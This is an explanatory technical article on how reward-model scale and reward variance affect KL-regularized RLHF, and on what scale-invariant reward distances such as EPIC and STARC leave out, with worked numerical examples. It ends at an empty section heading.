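# Reward scale and reward variance in KL-regularized RLHF, and what scale-invariant reward distances leave out

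## How a reward model steers a language model through RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tone. People compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a numerical score, called the reward. The language model then learns to produce answers with high rewards. OpenAI used this method for its InstructGPT models in 2022.

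Two reward models can rank answers the same way but score them on different scales. If one model scores two answers 1 and 2, and another scores them 10 and 20, both rank the second answer higher, but the gap between the scores is ten times larger in the second model. Whether the size of this gap matters depends on how training uses it.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic process into three steps. First, developers teach a raw language model, which only continues text, to answer questions, usually by having it imitate good examples (supervised fine-tuning). Without this step, Llama 3.1 405B Base continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then unrelated text about plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia. Second, developers collect human comparisons and train a reward model on them. Third, they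 train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, so RLHF uses comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a real example in which someone asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL replies "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and advises checking a recent source. The person prefers GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together make a preference pair.

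The pair does not show how much better the winner was. Some early projects asked people to mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert they reduced this to a win or loss before training the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes labelers ranking between four and nine answers to a prompt, in a dataset of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The data are also noisy, since any two labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

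To turn wins and losses into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired contests. Write r(y) for the reward of answer y to some prompt. The chance that a person prefers y to a rival answer y′ is then

P(y beats y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give y a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that y wins. The rewards therefore still reflect strength of preference, because the gap has to be wide to fit the data when labelers nearly always choose one kind of answer over another, and narrow when they split almost evenly.

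The reward model itself is typically a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. For each preference pair, training reduces the loss

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer's reward is 2 higher than the rejected answer's, 0.69 if the rewards are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen answer's reward is 2 lower. The loss keeps changing as the gap widens, even after the order is right, so the size of the rewards is meaningful at this stage. Two reward models can order every pair the same way and still fit the data differently, because one predicts that labelers will agree almost unanimously and the other predicts that they will split almost evenly.

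### The objective and its optimum

Two more terms are needed for the third step. The policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the same model from the start of RLHF. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference).

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To estimate it, one samples responses from the policy, takes the logarithm of the policy's probability for each response divided by the reference policy's, and averages. The result is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows large when the policy often produces responses that the reference policy would almost never give. The number β is the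 KL coefficient, which sets the price of drift. (Some papers write λ or τ.)

The penalty exists because the learned reward is only a proxy reward. It stands in for a ground-truth reward, which would capture what people actually want but which nobody can observe directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and to stop it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

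Developers usually keep β fixed during training. The original version of PPO (proximal policy optimization, the algorithm most associated with RLHF) could adjust β as training progressed, but *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that most recent implementations have dropped this feature. Its own runs mostly used β = 0.05. As of 2026, Lambert finds a KL penalty in most RLHF implementations. The penalty is much less common in reinforcement learning for mathematical and other reasoning, where rewards come from automatic checks and many developers switch it off. Questions about a fixed β therefore mainly concern RLHF.

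The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt x, the best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy π* gives each response its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by e raised to the power of reward over β and divided by Z(x), the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues derive this by first noting that both parts of the objective are averages over responses from the policy, so the objective is the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. This average equals the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*.

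For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so after renormalization C goes from the least likely response to the most likely.

| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
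| Optimum at β = 10 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | under 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

A large β keeps the policy close to the reference policy it started from. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference policy can produce, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning.

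A trained model may be far from the optimum that the formula describes. At β = 0.05, a one-point reward advantage multiplies the optimal odds of one response over another by e^20, or about 485 million. PPO only approximates the optimum, and a run of limited length may not come close to a factor that large.

Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the target. If the rewards of A, B and C all rise by 5 at β = 1, every multiplier grows by a factor of e^5, which the division by Z(x) cancels. The Bradley-Terry probabilities don't change either, since they depend only on differences between rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove the general result that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so the added amount may vary from prompt to prompt. The InstructGPT team used this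 freedom to shift its reward model so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average.

A reward therefore has no meaning by itself. Preference data do not fix a zero point for each prompt, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not show that the first answer was better. Only the gaps between responses to the same prompt carry information. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves these gaps unchanged, so any sensible comparison of two reward models has to ignore such shifts. Multiplying the rewards by a constant, however, rescales the gaps.

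### How training moves probability

Developers use policy gradient methods, such as PPO, because a language model has too many possible responses to compute π* directly. The policy generates responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then compares each score with a baseline, often the average score for that prompt, and makes responses above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. A response's advantage is its reward minus the average.

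In the example, the average reward under the reference policy is 0.7, so the advantages of A, B and C are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. At first, B and C become more probable and A becomes less probable. As C's probability grows, the average reward rises. Once it passes 1, B's reward is below average and B's probability starts to fall.

It is only a rule of thumb that responses with above-average reward gain probability. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) work out the dynamics for a simplified policy without a KL penalty. In their simplest case, a response's logit (the raw number the model converts into a probability) changes at a rate equal to the response's advantage times its current probability. A rare response's logit therefore changes slowly, however good the response is. If A, B and C instead start with probabilities of 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02, the logit of the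 mediocre B rises about six times as fast as that of the excellent C.

RLHF usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, so the net reward for each response is r − β log(π/π_ref). This lowers the net reward of responses that have become more likely than they were under the reference policy and raises it for those that have become less likely. At the start, the penalty is zero for every response because the two policies are the same. At the optimum, all responses have the same net reward, which is 1.03 for A, B and C when β = 1. No response is then above average, so the policy stops changing. How far it moves from the reference policy before that point depends on how large the reward gaps are relative to β.

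### Ranking accuracy and reward variance

Developers often have several reward models to choose from and want to know which is best before paying for a training run. The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs that a reward model puts in the same order as the ground-truth reward. Shang and colleagues attribute its popularity to convenience, since it requires only human preference labels, not access to the ground-truth reward.

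Ranking accuracy does not measure how far apart the rewards are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses reward variance for this, defined as the variance of the rewards over responses that the policy samples for one prompt. Researchers usually average it over many prompts. Reward variance equals half the expected squared gap between the rewards of two independently sampled responses, so it is high when a reward model clearly separates the responses that the policy tends to give. It differs from the variance of gradient estimates, a more familiar quantity in reinforcement learning that measures noise in the training updates.

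Suppose the three responses again have their original probabilities, and people prefer C to B and B to A. Reward model P gives the rewards used so far, and reward model Q gives a tenth of each.

| | Rewards of A, B, C | Ranking accuracy | Reward variance | Predicted chance that C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 1, 2 | 3 of 3 pairs | 0.61 | 88% |
| Q | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 of 3 pairs | 0.0061 | 55% |

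Both models order all three pairs correctly, but the variance under P is a hundred times the variance under Q. In general, multiplying all rewards by a number c multiplies their variance by c². The variance also depends on the policy. If the policy produced A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each, the variance under P would drop from 0.61 to about 0.05, even with the same reward model.

Real reward models do differ in this way. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* notes that reward models trained under different settings can have very different output ranges, although its PPO experiments were quite robust to this variation. P and Q score the same on a ranking benchmark. Several published reward distances, which measure how much two reward functions differ without training a policy on either, even treat P and Q as the same reward function. But β stays the same when the rewards shrink by a factor of ten.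 Should a comparison of reward models ignore reward scale when β is fixed?

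## The case for ignoring scale: reward distances built on policy ordering

The case for ignoring scale comes from general reinforcement learning, where agents play games or control robots and usually face no KL penalty. The argument is that a reward function exists to define which behaviour is better, so two reward functions that rank all behaviours the same way describe the same goal. A tenfold difference in size between them is then only a difference of units, like that between metres and decimetres.

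### Policy ordering

In the general setting, an agent in state s takes an action a, moves to a next state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The return is the sum of these rewards over time, with each step's reward multiplied by one more factor of γ than the last, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The policy ordering ranks all policies by expected return, with the optimal policies at the top. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies every policy's expected return by c, so the ordering stays the same.

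In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) compare this to the theory of choice under uncertainty. Suppose someone assigns a utility to each of a finite set of outcomes and prefers lotteries with higher expected utility. Two sets of utilities then give the same preferences between all lotteries exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A language model answering a prompt is a lottery over responses. So as long as training only maximizes expected reward, we cannot infer the scale of the reward from any choice between two policies.

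The ordering of policies depends on the relative gaps between rewards. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A policy that always gives B then has the same expected reward as one that picks A or C with equal probability. If C's reward is 10 instead, the second policy has an expected reward of 5, while the first still has 1. Both reward functions rank the three responses identically, but they order the policies differently. Policy ordering therefore keeps more information than ranking accuracy, and loses only the overall scale and the zero point.

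There is also a practical reason to distrust reward scale. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on preference comparisons and found that the exact strength of one regularization penalty hardly mattered, except that it largely controlled the scale of the outputs. A reward distance that counted scale would partly measure differences in settings like this one.

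L2 distance, the obvious way to compare two reward functions, is the square root of the summed squared differences between their values. Skalse and colleagues point out that it can be arbitrarily large between a reward function and a positive multiple of it, and arbitrarily small between a reward function and its negative if the rewards are small enough. The weak reward model Q from the earlier example, which gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, shows both problems. The last column gives the EPIC distance, which is scale-invariant, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

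| Compared with Q | Rewards of A, B, C | L2 distance | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, ten times Q | 0, 1, 2 | 2.01 | 0 |
| B and C swapped | 0, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| C raised to 1 | 0, 0.1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Q reversed | 0, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.45 | 1 |

By L2 distance, Q is over four times closer to its own reversal than to P, although Q and P agree about every policy.

### How EPIC works

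EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Gleave and colleagues wanted EPIC to replace what they call the rollout method, in which researchers train a policy on a learned reward and look at how it behaves. That method takes a lot of compute, and bad behavior may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. Good behavior can also hide errors in the reward. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A above C and C above B. The agent still goes to A, and nobody notices the error until A becomes unavailable and the agent picks C.

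EPIC compares the reward functions directly, in three steps.

The first step, canonicalization, removes differences that cannot affect the optimal policy. The main one is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state. The agent in effect receives a bonus for entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a long trajectory everything cancels except −Φ at the starting state, which no action can change. To strip this out, EPIC replaces each reward with

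C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action. The averages contain the same potentials as the original reward but with opposite signs, so two rewards that differ only by shaping become identical.

Next, EPIC computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonicalized rewards over a coverage distribution, a chosen collection of transitions such as those from an agent acting at random. Pearson correlation subtracts each variable's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and this division removes scale.

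The last step turns the correlation into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, opposite rewards a distance of 1, and uncorrelated rewards about 0.71. This distance is a pseudometric, which behaves like an ordinary distance except that two different functions can be zero apart. Because it obeys the triangle inequality, a reward model's distance from the ground-truth reward is at most its distance from a stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the ground truth. Gleave and colleagues therefore suggest that when the ground truth is hard to query, researchers can build one good stand-in and compare every new reward model with it.

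### EPIC for single responses

In single-turn language modelling the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and nothing follows. Setting γ to 0 removes two of the three averages, and what remains is

A(x, y) = r(x, y) − average reward for prompt x.

This is the response's advantage, as defined earlier. Potential shaping reduces to adding an arbitrary amount for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues found that preference data leaves the same amount undetermined. EPIC as published needs adjusting because it draws actions independently of states, which for text would mean scoring replies written for other prompts. Averaging over responses to the same prompt removes the same shifts and avoids those mismatches.

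If the coverage distribution uses the same responses, the advantages average zero for every prompt and the correlation becomes

ρ = E[A₁A₂] / √(E[A₁²] × E[A₂²]).

The averages run over all prompts together, so each reward model has one divisor for the whole dataset, and a rescaling that varies from prompt to prompt does not cancel. When the responses come from the policy in training, E[A²] is the reward variance averaged over prompts. EPIC therefore divides out the quantity that distinguishes P from Q. Q's advantages are a tenth of P's, so their correlation is 1 and the distance is 0.

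### STARC and the choice of what to remove

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances with the same general structure as EPIC. A STARC metric canonicalizes each reward function, divides the result by its norm (a measure of overall size), and measures the distance between the two normalized functions. This division puts all nonzero canonicalized rewards on the surface of a sphere, so they differ only in direction.

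The canonicalization removes more than EPIC's does. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Paying 1 in either case, or 2 in one case and 0 in the other, gives the same expected return for every policy. EPIC treats these as different rewards, and STARC treats them as the same. One canonicalization that does this is Value-Adjusted Levelling,

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

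where S′ is now a next state that the environment would really produce and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy. With this extra step, any STARC metric is zero exactly when two reward functions give the same policy ordering.

Using real next states also avoids a weakness in EPIC, which evaluates learned rewards on impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) identified this weakness and proposed DARD, a distance that uses a model of the environment to keep most of the evaluated transitions realistic.

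These refinements all concern next states, but a single-turn reward depends only on the prompt and the response. For such rewards, EPIC, DARD and the L2 version of STARC all subtract each prompt's average, divide by one overall size and compare the results. They differ at most in how they weight responses and in the units of the distance. The units are worth checking. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a STARC metric that runs from 0 to 1 and describes 0.5 as the value for unrelated rewards, but its formula gives 0.71, the same as EPIC's.

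### What the regret bounds guarantee

The two papers also prove that a small distance between two reward functions limits regret, the expected return lost under one reward function by following a policy chosen with the other.

EPIC's bound compares two policies, one optimal for reward R₁ and one optimal for reward R₂. The return that the R₂ policy loses, measured by R₁, is at most

16 × K × ‖R₁‖ × D / (1 − γ),

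where ‖R₁‖ is the L2 size of R₁ over the coverage distribution. K measures how badly that distribution under-represents what the optimal policies do. If an optimal policy makes some transition ten times as often as it appears in the coverage data, K is at least 10.

A distance of zero therefore means zero regret, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the distance grows. Suppose P is the ground truth and the learned reward swaps B and C, so the distance is 0.42. The optimal policy for the learned reward always gives B, and the true loss is 1. With the reference policy as coverage, K is 5 and the bound is about 35, although no policy can lose more than 2. The bound can be much looser for real language models, because if the best response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, K is at least a million.

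STARC's upper bound covers any two policies, optimal or not. Write J₁ and J₂ for expected return under the two rewards. If π₂ does at least as well as π₁ according to R₂, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The constant U depends on the environment and the chosen metric but not on the rewards. Skalse and colleagues express the loss as a share of the gap in return between the best and worst policies, because they consider an absolute loss uninformative when the unit is arbitrary. For example, a loss of 1 is 0.1% of the gap if returns range over 1,000, but about 91% if they range over 1.1.

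There is also a lower bound. For any two rewards, there are policies π₁ and π₂ such that switching from π₁ to π₂ does not lower the return under R₂ but lowers the return under R₁ by at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂), where L is another positive constant. A large distance therefore always means that harm is a real possibility. Any other pseudometric with both kinds of bound must agree with STARC up to constant factors, so Skalse and colleagues argue that we should not expect to improve on it substantially.

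The STARC paper proves that EPIC has neither of STARC's guarantees, which are an upper and a lower bound on regret. EPIC's own upper bound depends on the L2 size of the reward, which can be huge while the range of achievable returns is tiny. EPIC has no lower bound because it can assign a positive distance to rewards that order all policies identically. For DARD, the paper constructs an environment in which the lower bound fails and notes that nobody has proved an upper bound. Gleave and colleagues had already observed that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, since in some environments actions make no difference. STARC gets its lower bound by tying the distance to one environment.

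This dispute matters less for RLHF than for robotics. EPIC's failures come from parts of the reward that depend on the next state but never affect expected return. A reward that depends only on the prompt and response has no such parts once each prompt's average reward is subtracted.

The more important limit for RLHF is that all these bounds measure return as expected reward alone, without a KL penalty. EPIC's optimal policies maximize reward however far they drift from the reference policy. A STARC distance of zero guarantees that a policy change which raises expected reward under one function also raises it under the other. It doesn't determine how large a change training will make, which depends on the reward's scale when β is fixed.

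### Whether distance predicts training success

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards by regression on reward labels, from preference comparisons, and with two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert demonstrations. They added a fifth reward, Mirage, designed to get a misleadingly low distance from the ground truth. It matches the ground truth everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than at the goal. They then trained nine policies on each reward and measured their ground-truth returns, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

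| Training reward | EPIC distance, mixed coverage | EPIC distance, random coverage | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.03 | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.06 | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.40 | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.89 | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
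| Mirage | 0.40 | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance clearly separates the two learned rewards that worked from the two that failed. Four rewards are too few to show more than that, and the finer ranking did not hold in the new maze, where the preference-based reward beat both the regression reward, which was closer to the ground truth, and the ground truth itself. The distance also tracked regret at checkpoints during reward model training. In a simpler task, computing a rough version for 25 comparisons took 17 seconds, while training policies on five rewards with three random seeds each took about four hours.

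The measured distance between two rewards can depend heavily on coverage, as Mirage shows. A randomly acting agent seldom reaches the remote spot, so with random coverage Mirage looked closer to the ground truth than any learned reward did, yet a policy trained on it failed almost completely. Mixing random and expert behaviour revealed the mismatch. A similar risk arises in RLHF when a reward model overrates a kind of response that the reference policy rarely gives but the trained policy learns to produce.

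Skalse and colleagues ran a much larger test on small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric using the same L2 norm. Switching to the L1 norm, which sums absolute values, raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. These are strong results, but the test measured regret only for optimal policies without a KL penalty. Rescaling a reward cannot change those policies, so the test could not have revealed any harm from ignoring scale.

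Estimates can also be rough in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between the ground-truth reward and a shaped copy of it, when the correct value was 0. The estimates still put four altered rewards in the expected order. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) also object, in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, that estimating STARC's value functions can take about as much computation as the policy training STARC is supposed to avoid.

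The least favourable evidence comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), a study of systems in which a language model writes reward code for a simulated robot, trains a policy on it and revises the code. The study measured the EPIC distance from each round's best reward to the reference reward, which ships with the environment and is never shown to the language model. It covered four systems with ten random seeds and five rounds each, on ten tasks from the robot-manipulation benchmark Meta-World and four from the physics simulator MuJoCo.

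The generated rewards were much closer to the reference than random rewards were, with average distances on Meta-World of about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65. But among the generated rewards, distance barely predicted success. The pooled rank correlation between a reward's distance and its benchmark rank within a task was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks.

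This does not contradict the bounds, because the benchmark score differs from the reference reward. On Meta-World, the score is the share of attempts that succeed, while the reference reward also credits intermediate steps such as reaching and grasping, so a reward that credits different steps can still lead to a high success rate. The study also took its transitions from competent policies, which gives the narrow coverage that Gleave and colleagues advise against. Still, choosing among several reasonable rewards is the usual practical problem, and EPIC did not help with it here. The maze experiment was an easier test because its bad rewards were very bad.

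### Use on language-model reward models

No published study appears to use EPIC, DARD or STARC to compare reward models for text. The nearest case is *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which applies EPIC to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. The ground truth reward was whether the agent had reached a goal state. Because both rewards depended only on the state reached, canonicalization only subtracted a constant, and EPIC reduced to a plain correlation. Other uses are closer to the original setting. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) tracks EPIC distance in small grid-like tasks, where learned rewards began to drift from the ground truth after 400,000 training steps. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses STARC to analyse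 theoretically how wrong an inferred reward can be when the assumed model of human behaviour is inaccurate.

One likely reason for the gap is that the distances need a reference reward to compare against. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) recommends them when a dataset with ground-truth rewards exists, but RLHF usually has only preference labels. A researcher could use a large, carefully trained reward model as the stand-in for ground truth that Gleave and colleagues describe. Single-turn EPIC would then need only the scores that this model and the reward model being tested give to the same responses.

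Work on text rewards does use correlation, which also ignores scale. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward behind a language model's RLHF training and warns that even a high correlation with the original can hide differences in the regions that most influence policy updates. To check for this, the researchers went back to the rollout method. They trained a new policy on the reconstructed reward and found that it recovered 96–99% of the original policy's gains.

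## The case for keeping scale: a fixed KL coefficient turns it into behaviour

EPIC and STARC discard scale because it makes no difference to a policy that only maximizes expected reward. A KL penalty changes that. If we multiply every reward by c and leave β alone, the objective becomes

c × expected reward − β × KL = c × (expected reward − (β/c) × KL).

The factor c in front doesn't affect which policy is best, so the best policy for the multiplied rewards is the best policy for the original rewards with a penalty of β/c. This matches the formula for the optimum, which depends on rewards only through r/β. We can call β/c the effective KL coefficient. For example, training on rewards ten times as large at β = 0.05 has the same target as training on the original rewards at β = 0.005. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, two reward models can therefore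 agree on the ranking of every response pair and still lead to different policies.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how much of a reward function can be recovered from the policy it produces. A policy that is optimal for reward alone leaves the scale unknown. A policy that also earns a bonus of known strength for randomness, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, determines the reward except for potential shaping and changes that average out over next states. For single responses, only a constant for each prompt remains unknown. Adam Gleave and Joar Skalse, who led the papers introducing the scale-invariant distances EPIC and STARC respectively, both worked on this proof. They don't dispute that scale affects behaviour when the KL coefficient is fixed, and the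 disagreement is about which kind of training a distance should describe.

### One prompt at three reward scales

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The optimal policy gives the better response a probability of e/(e + 1), or 0.731. If we multiply the rewards by 0.1, this falls to 0.525. If we multiply them by 10, it rises to about 0.99995. The EPIC distance between any two of these three reward functions is 0.

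To see what the wrong scale costs, we can score each policy on the original objective, with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1. For any policy π, this objective equals its best possible value minus β times the KL divergence from π to the optimum π*, so

regret of π = β × KL(π, π*).

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) prove this for a single prompt. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) gives the version averaged over prompts.

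| Policy | Chance of better response | KL from reference | Objective | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, no training | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.120 |
| Optimum for rewards × 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.001 | 0.524 | 0.096 |
| Optimum for original rewards | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 | 0 |
| Optimum for rewards × 10 | 0.99995 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.313 |

Training on the smaller rewards achieves about a fifth of the possible gain. Training on the larger ones does worse than no training, because the policy gains 0.5 in expected reward but loses 0.693 to the KL penalty.

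These figures count the KL penalty as a real loss. The last policy has the highest expected reward of the four, but developers add the penalty because they trust the proxy reward only near the reference policy. Their choice of β sets how much drift they will accept for each point of reward. Regret here measures how far training departs from that choice, and doesn't directly measure how much people like the answers.

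Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) give a general bound on the regret from training on a learned reward in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. The regret is at most 1/β times the average squared difference between the learned and true rewards, over responses from the optimal policy for some blend of the two. The bound does not normalize the rewards first, so a wrong scale counts as an error. Because the error is squared, small errors cause little regret. In the example, multiplying the rewards by 1.1 causes a regret of only about 0.001.

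### How far the optimum moves

The size of the rewards relative to β also determines how far the optimal policy lies from the reference policy. Write η for 1/β, so that a larger η means a stronger pull from the reward. For the optimal policy at a given η, the KL divergence from the reference is

KL = η × E[r] − log Z.

When η increases slightly, log Z grows at the rate E[r], and E[r] grows at the rate Var(r), where the mean and variance are those under the optimal policy. The two E[r] terms cancel, which leaves

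rate of change of KL = η × Var(r).

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) and *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) both derive this formula. If the rewards are small compared with β, the policy hardly changes as η rises from 0 to 1/β, and the variance stays close to its value under the reference policy. Adding up the changes then gives

KL(optimum, reference) ≈ Var(r) / (2β²).

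So the standard deviation of the reward, divided by β, measures how far the optimum moves. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the approximation gives 0.125 against a true value of 0.111. The approximation is almost exact for rewards a tenth as large. For rewards ten times as large, it gives 12.5 when the true value is 0.693, because there are only two responses and a policy that nearly always picks the better one can barely move any further.

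Scale can still matter once rewards are large, because a language model can produce a vast number of responses and there is often a slightly better one to find. With only two possible responses, multiplying the rewards by 10 or by 100 gives practically the same policy. But suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy's responses are on average about 5 percentiles from the top. With rewards ten times as large, they are about half a percentile from the top. The KL divergence from the second policy to the first is about 1.4, and it stays at about 1.4 however small we make β.

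*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that the optimal policies for different transformations of a reward converge as β approaches zero. The expansions in the proof imply that all the transformations have the same slope at the highest reward, so the result doesn't cover multiplying the rewards by a constant, which changes that slope.

### What the size of a learned reward means

So far the scale could be arbitrary, and the identity would still hold. A stronger reason to keep scale is that it can carry information, since Bradley-Terry reward gaps are log-odds of preference. Substituting them into the formula for the optimum gives

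odds under the optimal policy = odds under the reference policy × (odds that people prefer the response)^(1/β).

At β = 1 and with equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy gives the better response as often as the reward model predicts people will prefer it, which is 73.1% of the time for a reward gap of 1 and 52.5% for a gap of 0.1. If the reward model is right about people, the small shift from 50% in the second case is appropriate, and rescaling the rewards to match those of other reward models would make the policy clearly favour a response that people barely prefer.

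The information about scale comes from labelers' inconsistency. If people always chose the response with the higher reward, however small the gap, we could learn only the order of the rewards from their choices. Skalse and colleagues (2022) show that comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise determine the scale, but they caution that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

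*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) helps explain where the unit of reward comes from. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person's opinion of a response is its reward plus random noise of a fixed size, and that noise sets the unit. If the model also learns how noisy opinions of each response are, doubling all the rewards and noise leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons no longer determine the scale.

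A large gap shows that people agree, but it doesn't show that the choice matters. Labelers may be almost unanimous that an answer without a typo is better, yet split evenly over two pieces of medical advice, one of which is dangerous.

In practice, several other things affect the scale:

- **Training length and regularization.** If each pair has only one label, a reward model that already orders every pair correctly can keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps. Only early stopping, a limit on the model's flexibility or a penalty on large values prevents this. Gleave and colleagues saw the effect of such a penalty in their own reward models.
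- **Label noise.** If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a true gap of 4 shrinks to about 2.05 and a true gap of 1 shrinks to about 0.78. The larger gap loses nearly half its size and the smaller one less than a quarter, so multiplying by a constant cannot undo the damage.
- **Differences between annotators.** Lamparth and colleagues describe expert preference data where the fitted model gives each annotator a separate slope, which is in effect a personal reward scale. The released labels leave the slopes out, so later users cannot recover them.

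The scale of a published reward model is therefore partly informative and partly accidental. Developers can check it against held-out comparisons. If the rewards are correctly scaled as log-odds, people should choose the higher-scoring response in about 73% of pairs with a predicted gap of 1. If people choose it much less often, the rewards are too large, and the developer has a reason to shrink them without reference to any other reward model.

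### How removing a bias changes the scale

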